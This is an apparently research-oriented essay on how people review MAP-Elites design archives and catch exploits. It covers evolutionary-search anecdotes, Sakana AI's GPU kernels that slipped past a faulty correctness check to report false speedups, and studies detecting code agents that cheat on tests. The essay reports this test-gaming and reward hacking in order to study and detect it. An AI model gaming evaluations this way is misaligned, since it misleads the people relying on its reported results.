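*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who use evolutionary search. Many are about exploits, and several describe how someone discovered them.

Peter Krcah wanted to breed virtual creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached, and some did well by being tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Judging by the scores alone, some creatures improved their jumps nearly tenfold, though they were also extremely tall. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a long pole with a heavy head, and that its foot swung up into the air as it toppled over. The simulator was working correctly, but the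 score didn't require a jump.

In Robert Feldt's 1997 case, by contrast, the simulator was at fault and the score was the first clue. Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The problem was hard, so Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Feldt could find no bug in the search algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. Some solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. These solutions then received a perfect score because zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

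A designer who receives a finished archive would lack Feldt's clue, because an archive usually doesn't show how quickly the scores rose. That history would be easy to keep. A reviewer should know if every cell fills with near-perfect designs in the first few rounds of a supposedly hard problem.

Marc Schoenauer's story comes closest to a final choice by an expert. The search had to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, and its results were scored by a standard measure in geology. The experimenters were delighted with the high-scoring layouts, but an expert in seismic data rejected them on sight because they showed chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with any experience would accept. The expert could see the problem without rerunning anything because he or she knew what rock layers look like. The experimenters had missed it, although they knew the search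 and the score.

Simulator errors can also be visible in how a design behaves. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used coarser time steps for robots with fewer parts. Some robots shrank to a few parts, and their undersides then sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Anyone who sees the video frames would doubt this motion. A steady drag figure for an airfoil gives no such visible sign of error, so these robots are a poor guide to how often a person would catch a wrong number like F's.

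Odd-looking designs can also be good. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find walking gaits for a six-legged robot and arranged them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought no gait could fill the cell for zero foot contact, but the algorithm found one. Video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows. Babak Hodjat's team became suspicious of a program that seemed too short to do its job, tested it on every possible input and found that it was correct. A reviewer who rejects every strange design will catch some exploits but also discard some of the unexpected solutions that are a reason to use a quality-diversity algorithm.

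Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at pictures or videos of their simulated solutions. That seems right for creatures and robots, where the exploit is often in the movement. For shells and airfoils, researchers would probably need a picture of the air flow, since the simulator might have got the flow wrong and a drawing of the outline doesn't show it.

### Second simulators and physical tests

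A second simulator helps if it makes different errors from the first. If an independent program gives F a drag of 6 N and the original gave 4.4 N, the designer knows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which. Two simulators that leave out the same thing can agree and both be wrong. The three-dimensional building simulations by Hagg and colleagues left out the ground, and another program that also left it out could well have confirmed their results.

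A wind tunnel could settle the matter for F, but a physical test has a version of Drela's problem, because it covers only the conditions of the test. In one story collected by Lehman and colleagues, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell two signals apart, working directly on a real chip rather than in a simulator. The circuit worked perfectly, but only in the temperature conditions of that laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Testing it on a second chip or in a warmer room would have revealed the problem, while more tests on the same bench would not.

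### Sakana's archive of GPU programs

The best-documented recent case of a fault in evaluation code comes from a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write faster *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the archive that Sakana released with it. The archive contains many kernels for each of about 250 tasks, with a measured speed for each kernel. Unlike a MAP-Elites map, it has no grid of features.

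The dataset that Sakana called "verified" holds 30,615 kernels. The evaluation code had marked 17,481 of them as correct, and 8,690 ran faster than the ordinary PyTorch version. The web page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* advertised speedups of up to 381 times.

Outsiders soon found that some of this was false. A user of X (formerly Twitter) known as main_horse tested the kernels and helped identify the fault, and the revised paper credits them. According to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had promised a speedup. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed to another warning sign in the numbers, as Sakana had run the benchmark twice and got wildly different results.

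The evaluation code had a memory-handling fault that in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check and get a fast time without doing the work.

Sakana's researchers knew that such exploits were possible. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported at launch that the company had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated on the benchmark. The revised paper states that the team checked its top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that was trivial or exploited the test. If the team made those checks before publication, the checks were not enough, even though people with the right expertise were looking for this kind of problem.

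The company apologized within days. In the statement Halfacree quotes, it said it had strengthened the code that checks and times the kernels and would revise the paper. It also disclosed that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Nikkei Asia, in a headline carried by Techmeme, reported that Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, now expected a gain of about 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results.

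The tasks caused part of the trouble. The revised paper still lists a 112-fold speedup on a task that normalizes groups of numbers and then averages them. Normalizing sets each group's average to zero unless a later adjustment shifts it, so the correct answer is probably close to zero for any input. A program could return that answer with hardly any work and pass a properly run test. The flaw would be a missing requirement, because the test doesn't require a method that works on a useful problem.

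In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a stricter test in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The test runs each kernel with several kinds of input and starting values, and measures its running time in more than one way. The researchers also ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the original benchmark tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13 times, but this fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known flaws. The difference shows how much a few flawed tasks can raise an average, but the figures are for new kernels, so they don't show how much of the February archive was false.

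Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the archive itself in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, to get a fair comparison for their own system at NVIDIA. They chose 59 tasks, two of which had no correct kernel in the archive. For each of the other 57, a language model reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel, moving to the next fastest after each rejection. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 tasks, which implies nearly 400 rejections. The accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch.

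Not all of those rejections were exploits, because the reviewer also turned down kernels that merely called existing library functions, which work properly but weren't what the researchers wanted to measure. The reviewer is also a language model, which can make mistakes, and it began with the fastest kernels, where false results are likely to be concentrated. But a person making a final choice usually starts there too, and someone who took the fastest kernel for each task would have made many bad choices.

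### How far a plausibility bound helps

Sakana had used KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford. Its maintainers later released a new version with fixes to many tasks and a wider range of random test inputs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* also explains how to check a kernel's speed against the limits of the hardware by calculating the least time the job could take.

Their example multiplies two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an Nvidia H100 processor:

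- The job needs about 2 × 4,096³ arithmetic operations, or 137 billion. At its peak the processor performs 990 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- The processor also has to read two tables from memory and write one, about 96 megabytes in all. At 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The larger figure is the bound. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong with the kernel or the measurement. The maintainers add that real kernels rarely come close to the limit, so a time just above it also deserves a closer look.

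A program can apply this check to every entry in an archive without a second simulator or any judgment about the code, but the check misses many exploits. Suppose a legitimate kernel takes 0.6 milliseconds and another takes 0.3 because it skips half the work. The second is an exploit, but it still takes more than twice as long as the bound, so the check misses it. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the hardware limit, and the check rarely fired because most of the kernels that gamed the test were not that fast. Their language-model reviewer, which read the code, caught many more. Without that reviewer, the average speedup of one of their systems would have been 5.34 times instead of 2.85.

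A similar bound for velomobile shells is easy to sketch. Even a perfectly streamlined shell has friction with the air, and a flat plate in smooth flow gives a rough minimum:

D = ½ρv² × S × 1.328/√Re

Here ρ is the density of air, v the speed, S the surface area of the shell and Re the Reynolds number, which depends on speed and length. For a shell 2.5 metres long with 4 square metres of surface, moving at 20 metres per second, the formula gives a drag of about 0.7 newtons. A computed drag of 0.3 newtons for that shell would be suspect. F's false figure of 4.4 newtons is well above this, so it passes, as would almost any error that makes a mediocre shell look good.

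Bounds therefore mostly catch absurd results. They are still useful because absurd results tend to rank at the top, and a tired reviewer may not notice that they are absurd. The KernelBench maintainers don't rely on bounds alone. They report that new exploits, often harder to detect, keep appearing after they patch the old ones, and they strongly recommend carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even after it has passed every automated check.

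### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

Krcah watched the creatures and saw the trick, the seismic expert rejected the rocks at once, and outsiders exposed Sakana's kernels within days. These cases are weak evidence that people are good at catching exploits, because an exploit that nobody caught could not have been reported.

The detection rate is the share of exploits that researchers catch. It can't be calculated from stories about exploits, because those include only the ones that were caught. If researchers caught 30 exploits, the rate would be 75% if they missed 10 and about 3% if they missed 1,000.

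The collection also favors memorable cases. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and not all of those are about exploits. A creature that somersaults instead of jumping makes a better story than a shell whose real drag is 8% higher than the simulated value, which perhaps nobody would notice. So the cases can't show which signs best reveal exploits either. Exploits that look ridiculous are probably overrepresented, which makes visual inspection seem more effective than it is.

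The people who caught these exploits were also better placed to do so than most designers would be. Feldt could search the simulator's code for the error. Drela had helped write a program that could compute a full drag curve. Outsiders could run Sakana's kernels because the company had published them. A designer scrolling through pictures of several hundred shells may not have the simulator or the time to run such checks.

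The stories show that people have caught exploits by looking at a design, watching it move or questioning a suspicious number. In none of them did anyone catch one with a second simulator or a wind tunnel. Sakana's case also shows that experts who have already found some exploits can miss others. Measuring how often reviewers catch exploits requires knowing about the ones they miss. Researchers could plant known exploits in an archive and count how many of them reviewers reject. They could also test every design by a better method that the search had no access to, and compare the results with the reviewers' choices.

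Researchers have begun to look for such exploits in software. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gives AI agents a test that is easy to run and keeps back a set of real tasks, so that exploits show up as programs that improve only on the test. The study covers thousands of runs, including some on GPU kernels. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways of detecting programs that cheat on coding problems: extra tests that the agent never sees, language models acting as judges, and a check for edited test files. The judges did very well in clear-cut cases, and the extra tests added little. Lynch and Rosenfeld checked these methods against one another and against human review, so their comparison can't show how many exploits the human reviewers missed.

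## How do people choose when shown the best designs, and do they notice false ones?

Anecdotes can't show how often people catch exploits, so the next best evidence is what people do when shown a gallery of designs. In one of the largest studies of this kind, *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024) analyzed 808 sessions of an online game, the Genetic Car Designer, played by members of the public in August and September 2022. They then ran a lab study with 12 engineering students. In both studies, people could take designs from MAP-Elites galleries or from a gallery of randomly picked designs. Participants weren't asked to catch exploits, but the results show a good deal about what people look at when they choose.

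### How the car game works

The player designs a two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. The body is a polygon with 3 to 24 corners, and the car has 1 to 12 wheels. Each corner takes one number, each wheel takes five (position, radius, mass, motor speed and suspension stiffness), and one more number sets the mass of the body. A car with 6 corners and 2 wheels has 6 + 5 × 2 + 1 = 17 numbers. A physics engine made for video games drops the car onto a course, and the car's score is the distance it covers.

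An evolutionary algorithm works on the same problem at the same time, with twelve cars per generation. The player can leave it alone, build cars in an editor, or send it cars from the galleries to test again or to breed from. Three galleries use MAP-Elites. Each divides one feature into 12 cells and shows the best car found for each cell. The features are average wheel speed, average wheel radius, and a measure of the car's geometry. The fourth gallery, the control, shows cars picked at random from all those tested so far. Every car appears as a still picture with its score. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, the later journal version of the paper, Walton, Evans and colleagues explain that players did not know which features the galleries used.

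None of this is quite a final choice, because no player had to name one car as the winner. A pick from a gallery goes back into the search, and the result of a session is the car with the highest score, whoever or whatever produced it. The galleries are also tiny compared with an archive of several hundred elites.

### Who used the galleries, and what they gained

In half of the 808 sessions, the player let the algorithm run without intervening. In 36%, the player used only the editor. In the remaining 14%, about 113 sessions, the player also picked designs from the galleries. Players visited at least one gallery in 46% of the 404 active sessions, or about 186, so some looked without picking a design.

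Walton and colleagues measured improvement from the best car in the first, random generation to the best car of the session.

| Sessions | Average length | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Player did nothing | 7 minutes | 124% |
| Player used only the editor | 12 minutes | 243% |
| Player picked from a gallery | 28 minutes | 420% |
| Active player, opened no gallery | 9 minutes | 197% |
| Active player, opened a gallery | 23 minutes | 373% |

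The 420% figure has a standard error of 140 percentage points, and the researchers found no statistical difference between people who picked from galleries and people who used only the editor. They did find a statistical difference between active players who opened a gallery and those who didn't.

I would not read much into that difference, a cautious analyst might say, and the reason is that players sorted themselves into these groups.

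Players who opened a gallery improved their cars 1.9 times as much as the others, but they also stayed 2.4 times as long. The algorithm keeps breeding better cars while the session is open, so the extra time could account for the whole gain. Players who enjoy the game stay longer and also explore more of its menus. In the lab study, where every session had the same number of generations, improvement did not correlate with time spent in either gallery or with the number of picks from it.

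The percentages also depend on luck in the first generation, where the best car scored anywhere from 2.95 to 467. A player who starts at 3 and reaches 300 has improved by 9,900%, while one who goes from 300 to 400 has improved by 33%. The groups' starting scores didn't differ detectably, but a few low ones can still greatly raise a group's average improvement.

Players did not spend detectably more time in the MAP-Elites galleries than in the random one, but they picked more from them. Among players who used both the editor and the galleries, an average of 23.2% of picks came from the wheel-speed gallery, 17.3% from the wheel-size gallery, 15.0% from the geometry gallery, 8.9% from the random gallery and 32.2% from the editor. Walton and colleagues warn that the galleries offered different numbers of distinct cars over a session, which may explain part of the difference in picks.

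This matters for exploits because the players drew most heavily on the galleries most likely to show a car with a false score. A car whose distance is too high by mistake will take its cell in a MAP-Elites gallery, as shell F did in the toy grid. In the random gallery, it is one car among all those tested and will seldom appear.

### Two accounts of the same data

The preprint and the journal version describe the same 808 sessions and 12 students, but the conclusions in their abstracts differ. In the preprint, Walton and colleagues write that neither study gives convincing evidence that MAP-Elites suggestions help the design process more than a random selection does, though they suspect that a mixture of the two is useful. In the journal abstract, they write that exposure to MAP-Elites galleries significantly increased people's engagement and led to better designs.

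The preprint and the journal version report nearly the same numbers but emphasize different comparisons. The preprint's conclusion compares MAP-Elites with random picks, while the journal version's headline claim rests largely on comparing people who opened galleries with people who didn't. Later in the journal version, the researchers acknowledge that neither kind of gallery is necessarily more valuable, and that longer sessions may explain the better cars.

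Swansea University's *Can AI make us more creative?* (2025), a press release, makes even stronger claims. It refers to more than 800 participants, although the researchers counted sessions and could not tell whether one person had played several. It also quotes Walton saying that participants responded best to galleries with a wide variety of ideas, "including bad ones!" The lab study offers some support for this, since one student deliberately picked poor cars to explore new ideas. But nobody assigned some people to varied galleries and others to uniform ones and compared the results.

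The preprint's reading is the better one for understanding how people use *elites*, because only the random gallery separates the effect of seeing the best designs from the effect of seeing any designs at all. The enthusiasm for bad designs is also justified only up to a point, since a false score does little harm to someone browsing for inspiration but a lot to someone about to build the car.

### Scores, looks and trust in the lab

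The 12 lab participants were Swansea University students who had an engineering degree or were working towards one. They all used the same course, starting cars and 40 generations. Each had two galleries with neutral names, "Insights 1" and "Insights 2". One showed the MAP-Elites geometry gallery and the other showed random picks, and neither the students nor the researchers knew which was which until the analysis.

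Nine students picked designs from a gallery, and all nine took more from MAP-Elites than from the random gallery. Of the twelve students asked which gallery they would trust more for recommendations, five named MAP-Elites, five named the random gallery and two named neither. Six said MAP-Elites presented better solutions, four said the random gallery did and two said neither. The four weren't necessarily wrong, since a MAP-Elites gallery includes weak cars from cells where the search found nothing better. Still, half of these engineering students did not say MAP-Elites had the better solutions, even though every car had its score next to it.

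When the researchers asked how easy it was to decide, seven students described their method. Six used the score and two used the car's appearance, with one student using both. The journal version instead reports that 58% focused on the score, which matches the seven of twelve students who mentioned the score in any of their answers. Five of the twelve mentioned appearance in any of theirs, so appearance played a larger part than either summary suggests.

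Participant H, a student in the lab study, described choosing by score most plainly: "Simply looking for the highest values." But H was also the one who used both scores and instinct about what a car should look like, and the one who picked poor cars to explore new ideas. H's first ideas about how a car should look tended to perform worse, which may be the most relevant detail in the study. Designers who repeatedly find that the score is right and their own judgment is wrong have good reason to defer to the score, and after seeing many correct scores they will probably trust a false one too.

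Nine of the 12 said they trusted the results of the car designer, two had reservations, and one did not trust them. These answers don't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To measure either, a researcher has to know which advice was wrong. Nobody had established that any of the scores in the lab were false, so trusting them may have been entirely reasonable.

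The students' stated habits didn't predict their trust in the car designer either. Before the task, seven students said they always double-check results from automated methods, but five of them later said they trusted the car designer without reservation. The one student who distrusted it had said beforehand that they don't always double-check.

Walton and colleagues mention that the physics engine did not always give the same car the same result. A car that had one lucky run would keep its high score and its cell in the archive. A student could have discovered this by running the car again in the editor, but the researchers don't report whether anyone did.

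In an earlier survey that Walton and colleagues cite, engineers commonly distrusted automated design algorithms and wanted to stay involved in the process. Practicing engineers might therefore catch more exploits than the students would, but also reject more good designs.

### The cars that went too far

Some public sessions produced impossible scores. Walton and colleagues calculated the greatest distance a car could travel and removed every session whose final score exceeded it. They suspected that errors in the physics engine or players tampering with the game had caused these scores. They also removed sessions in which the engine had returned something that wasn't a number.

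A plausibility bound caught these cars, and it is unknown whether any player noticed them. The researchers don't report how many sessions they removed for this reason. If the final score was simply the highest one found, the removal would have hidden good judgment as well as bad, because a player who saw an impossible car and refused to use it would still have lost their session. As elsewhere, the bound would also miss a car that used a glitch to reach an excellent but plausible distance, and the 808 sessions may include some such cars.

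The discarded sessions are worth re-examining. If the logs identify individual cars, they would show whether players chose the impossible ones for breeding. The sample would be small and messy, but it would record how people responded to real exploits that nobody had warned them about.

### Judging strength by eye

A reviewer who doesn't trust the number has to evaluate the design itself. How well can people judge engineering performance from a picture?

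Burnap, Ren and colleagues (2015), in *When Crowdsourcing Fails*, asked 181 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate the strength of eight load-bearing brackets that all contained the same amount of material. Participants looked at the whole set for at least 20 seconds, then rated each bracket from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong). The researchers took the true strengths from a structural simulation and put them on the same scale. They scored each group by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the ratings and the true values.

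If the true strengths were evenly spaced from 1 to 5, rating every bracket a 3 would give an error of 1.7, and rating them in exactly the reverse order would give 6.9. Averaging the ratings of all 181 people gave an error of 1.0, which is better than rating every bracket a 3 but still typically a full point off.

Sorting people by how similar their ratings were produced five groups. One was fairly accurate, with an error of 0.54. The other four had errors of 1.4, 1.7, 2.2 and 6.0. The members of each group agreed with one another, even in the four groups that were wrong. The worst group came close to ranking the brackets backwards, perhaps because some of its members misread the scale.

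Burnap and colleagues expected the inexpert raters to guess more or less at random, so they built a statistical model that gave more weight to people whose ratings looked consistent. It did worse than a plain average, with an error of 1.7, because the wrong groups were just as consistent as the accurate one. Removing the four wrong groups raised the error of the plain average to 1.2, because some of the mistakes had been cancelling each other out.

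A colleague's agreement is therefore weak evidence for anyone reviewing an archive, because two people who think a shell looks slippery may share the same misconception about air flow. Even the accurate group was typically off by about 0.7 of a point on a scale spanning four points, so its members could not have spotted a strength figure that was wrong by 10%. Brackets are also easier to judge than wings, because most people have some feeling for how a shelf support bends, but hardly anyone can see a separation bubble in the outline of a wing.

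These participants came from an open call, and the researchers identified the accurate group only afterwards, by its results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how professional structural engineers would have done.

### Spotting a bad wind simulation

Staffelbach, Sempolinski and colleagues (2015), in *Lessons Learned from Crowdsourcing Complex Engineering Tasks*, studied a task closer to the reviewer's real problem. They asked people to look at the output of simulations of wind flow around the cross-section of a building and reject the ones that had gone wrong. Participants saw a colored picture of the wind speed, a graph of the speed behind the building and a graph of the sideways force over time. For each of these, they answered whether the simulation was worth keeping.

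Everyone first read a four-to-five-page tutorial on the signs of a faulty run. One example shows a smooth picture next to a grainy one. The smooth picture is worthless because the wake behind the building doesn't swing from side to side as it should, while the grainy one is fine, so anyone judging by smoothness alone would get both wrong.

The participants were crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and civil engineering graduate students from two universities, one in the United States and one in China. The crowd workers agreed with an expert's answers about 79% of the time, and the students about 68%.

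Those figures overstate how well everyone judged the simulations. The expert answered "keep" three times as often as "reject", so a person who always answered "keep" would have scored 75% without catching a single bad simulation. The engineering students scored lower than that.

Staffelbach and colleagues also report how often each group said "keep", so we can estimate the share of bad results that people caught. Crowd workers with Amazon's "Master" rating rejected about 27% of the results, and the expert rejected 25%. If x is the share that both rejected and y is the share that only the workers rejected, then x + y = 0.27. The workers agreed with the expert on 80% of the results, counting both shared rejections and shared keeps, so x + (0.75 − y) = 0.80. This gives x ≈ 0.16 and y ≈ 0.11. If we treat the expert's judgments as correct, the workers caught about 0.16/0.25 = 64% of the bad results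 and wrongly rejected about 0.11/0.75 = 15% of the good ones.

| Group | Agreement with the expert | Bad results caught | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, "Master" rating | 80% | 64% | 15% |
| Other crowd workers | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| Students, China | 69% | 57% | 27% |
| Students, United States | 68% | 45% | 25% |

The last two columns are rough because the calculation ignores people who answered "unable to determine" and uses two figures that don't come from exactly the same participants. There were only 19 students, whose professor had assigned them the work, whereas the crowd figures cover people who qualified after a first batch and chose to finish all thirteen. Staffelbach and colleagues suspect that the students had their own ideas about what good data looks like and relied less on the tutorial.

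Even so, this is the closest any of these studies comes to a detection rate. After training in what to look for, the best groups still missed about a third of the bad results. The participants also knew that some simulations were faulty and that their job was to find them. Designers choosing from an archive usually get no such guidance about exploits. A search also favors designs that score well, so it tends to collect errors that look like success, whereas the faulty wind simulations had failed in ordinary ways.

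In a second phase, participants ran as many of their own simulations of a building as they liked and submitted the one they thought best. Of the 17 that graduate students submitted, eight were good, four were slightly off and five had at least one output that was clearly wrong. Some of those five students may have had nothing better to submit. But all five had received the training, and the student groups averaged between 12 and 18 simulations per person.

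The expert was fallible too. After seeing the crowd's answers, he changed his mind about one of the simulations.

### Following an automated suggestion

The highest-scoring elite is a kind of recommendation, even if it isn't labeled as one. Research on how people respond to AI advice gives some idea of what happens when such a recommendation is bad.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment in which pilots had to choose an airport. In one scenario, the AI system recommended Hanover and the company preferred it, but the traffic there was a reason to avoid it. The researchers defined over-reliance as choosing Hanover without considering the traffic. One of the eight pilots without AI support did this, compared with six of the eight who saw a recommendation. With two other forms of AI support, the numbers were four and three. The groups were very small, and the estimated sixfold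 increase in risk has a confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. But the pilots were working on a problem from their own job, and they could have found the fault by asking an ordinary question about traffic.

Expertise gives people only limited protection against an AI system's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with members of the public in judging tutoring decisions. When the AI system gave a wrong label, members of the public answered wrongly 75.5% of the time and tutors 66%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

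Practice with the tool may not help either. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), an overview, describes an experiment in which over-reliance grew as people kept using a system that recommended complete decisions. This happened even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation. An engineer who uses the same archive software for a year might well check its designs less by the end than at the start.

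*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) is closer to airfoil design than the airport and tutoring examples, since its participants designed gear trains with a model that suggested the next part. One participant who knew little about gears decided to "trust the AI" and take the top pick. More surprisingly, so did an experienced gear designer. When the model once rated all the options as equally likely, this designer became indecisive and frustrated instead of falling back on their own intuition. These observations cover only two people, and taking the top pick is a mistake only when that pick is bad, but they suggest that an expert can stop using their expertise when shown a ranking.

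All of these systems present one answer or a short ranking. An archive presents hundreds, which could make people compare more and defer less, or could lead them to go straight to the brightest cell on the map. The car study slightly supports the second possibility, but its galleries had 12 cars each and no known errors.

### Shell structures at an engineering firm

Practicing engineers have worked with MAP-Elites archives, and it would be useful to know what they did with them. *Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of MAP-Elites for thin concrete roofs, developed with staff of the engineering firm AKT II, three of whom co-wrote the paper. This version runs inside Rhino and Grasshopper, design software that architects and engineers already use.

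The program keeps two archives, each with 16 × 16 cells. One holds roofs that sag no further than a limit the designer sets, 5 or 6 centimetres in the tests. The other holds the roofs that exceed this limit by the least. Among the acceptable roofs, those with lower elastic energy, which roughly means stiffer ones, get a higher fitness score. The program simulated every roof it tried, 50,000 per run, so the archives contain no surrogate predictions. Acceptable roofs filled about 94% of the cells (241 designs) in the simplest test and about 67% (171 designs) in a more complex one.

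The engineers' recorded involvement came before the search, when they set the feature ranges for the simple test and supplied the kind of problem the firm meets in practice. Sfikas and colleagues report no case of an engineer choosing a roof from the finished map, and they leave trials in everyday professional work to future research.

The paper hints that engineers' intuition would be less reliable for complex designs. For the simple square roof, the good shapes were largely known beforehand, and the researchers used them to check that the algorithm worked, so an engineer would have a fair chance of noticing a false score. For the complex roof, with 29 adjustable points, the general pattern still matched intuition, as more symmetrical roofs did better. But Sfikas and colleagues remark that engineers often can't easily foresee the best solutions to problems of this size, which are the problems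 people want an archive for.

The simulated complex roof also carried only its own weight, with no snow or wind, and the only constraint was on sagging. Thin shells can buckle, and uneven snow can be much harder on them than an even load. A roof that does well in this archive might buckle or fail under uneven snow, just as Drela's airfoils did well only at the lift they were scored on. A structural engineer would probably ask about snow. A trial could have recorded whether they still would when shown 171 attractive roofs colored by fitness.

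### Planting exploits in an archive

The direct way to find out is to give people an archive that contains known exploits. The experiment would need some care, but none of its parts is unusual.

The researchers would first need realistic exploits. They could produce them by deliberately putting a fault into a simulator, running MAP-Elites on it, and then evaluating every elite with the correct simulator. The elites whose scores drop sharply are the exploits. This would work better than typing a false score into an archive by hand, because a single altered score would stand out from its neighbors, while in a real search the descendants of a successful exploit spread into the cells around it. Airfoils would suit this method well because they are quick to simulate. To test other sources of exploits separately, the researchers could build one archive with a score that omits a requirement and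 another with a surrogate model that has too little data.

The participants should include specialists in the field, engineers from other fields, and people with no training. Within each group, people should be randomly assigned to see either the designs with their scores or the designs alone, because self-selection makes the car sessions hard to interpret. Everyone should get an archive of the same size, so that differences in fatigue aren't mistaken for differences in skill.

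The participants should do two tasks in a fixed order. They first choose three designs to build, with no mention of exploits. Then they learn that some of the scores are false and mark the ones they suspect. The first task measures how people choose in ordinary work, and the second measures how well they can spot exploits when warned. If specialists find most of the exploits when warned but choose them freely when not, a warning label would help more than further training.

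The researchers would have to count the good designs that people reject as well as the exploits they catch, because a reviewer who rejects half of all designs at random catches about half of the exploits. In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI system's recommendation accepted less bad advice but also rejected more good advice. People who could choose when to ask a peer for a second opinion sometimes avoided rejecting more good advice. Adding a button to the archive that runs a second simulator could test the same idea on designs.

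Hiding the scores would probably make some exploits easier to notice and others harder. If a velomobile shell has no room for the rider's knees, people might be more likely to notice when no score distracts them from the shape. Shell F from the toy grid, however, has an ordinary shape, and only its drag figure of 4.4 N is false. People who can't see that figure can't notice the error, though they also have less reason to choose F. A third condition, in which people estimate how good a design is before seeing its score, would therefore be useful. A large gap between the estimate and the score would at least give them a reason to question the score, although the bracket ratings suggest that many of these gaps would come from errors in people's estimates.

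The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. Distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 93 independent judgments per group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Ten engineers who each see ten exploits would supply 100 judgments, but one person's judgments tend to be similar, so more would be needed. The car study had 12 students in its lab, and the airport study had eight pilots per group. A test with three levels of expertise and three ways of presenting the scores would need nine groups, three of them made up of specialists.

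## How does the work of review grow with the size of the archive?

A designer with a map of 577 airfoils may want to choose one, check the one they chose, or vouch for the whole map so that colleagues can rely on it. Checking one airfoil takes the same time whatever the size of the map. Choosing one usually takes longer with a bigger map, and vouching for the whole map always takes longer.

### Choosing, checking and vouching

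A grid with k divisions on each of d features has k^d cells. Two features with 25 divisions each give 625 cells, a third feature raises this to 15,625, and a fourth to 390,625. Some cells stay empty, as 48 did in the airfoil map, so k^d is an upper limit on the number of designs.

Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to look at a design and its score. Looking at all 577 airfoils then takes 4.8 hours. The finer velomobile map, with 250 × 250 cells, takes about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks.

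Comparing every design with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n designs, or 166,176 for 577 airfoils. Finding a favorite takes only n − 1 comparisons, or 576 here, in a knockout, where the person keeps the better of two designs and compares it with the next one. But a knockout requires consistent judgments. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on the order in which the designs appear, and the knockout doesn't reveal the contradiction.

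| Task | 25 designs | 577 designs | 62,500 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at each design for 30 seconds | 12.5 minutes | 4.8 hours | 521 hours |
| Compare every pair for 30 seconds | 2.5 hours | 1,385 hours | 16 million hours |
| Simulate one chosen design | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Simulate every design | 50 minutes | 19 hours | 2,083 hours |

The last two rows use the rough time for simulating one velomobile shell.

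Designers can use the axes of the map to skip most of the review. A designer who knows roughly how large and how curved a shell should be can go straight to a block of 5 × 5 cells and look at 25 shells in 12.5 minutes, however big the rest of the map is. Designers who want to browse the map to find out what they like, as in design by shopping, can't take this shortcut.

Vouching has no such shortcut, because the person must also answer for the designs nobody chose. Thirty seconds per design wouldn't be enough either, because looking at a design can't reveal an error like shell F's.

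### An archive that kept growing

With a grid, the user sets the maximum number of designs in advance. Some archives have no grid, and their size depends on what the search finds. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a system of this kind, developed at Sakana AI, that recommends items such as companies to acquire or research papers to read. Each entry in the archive pairs an item with a written reason for choosing it. A language model compares each new entry with its three nearest neighbors in the archive. If the entry is novel, it is added at once; otherwise it must beat its nearest neighbor to replace it.

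Each run made 1,000 evaluations. Diversity, measured as the average dissimilarity between two entries, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, but the archive kept growing. Its average final size ranged from 54 customer profiles for an online course to 789 papers for a researcher at a startup.

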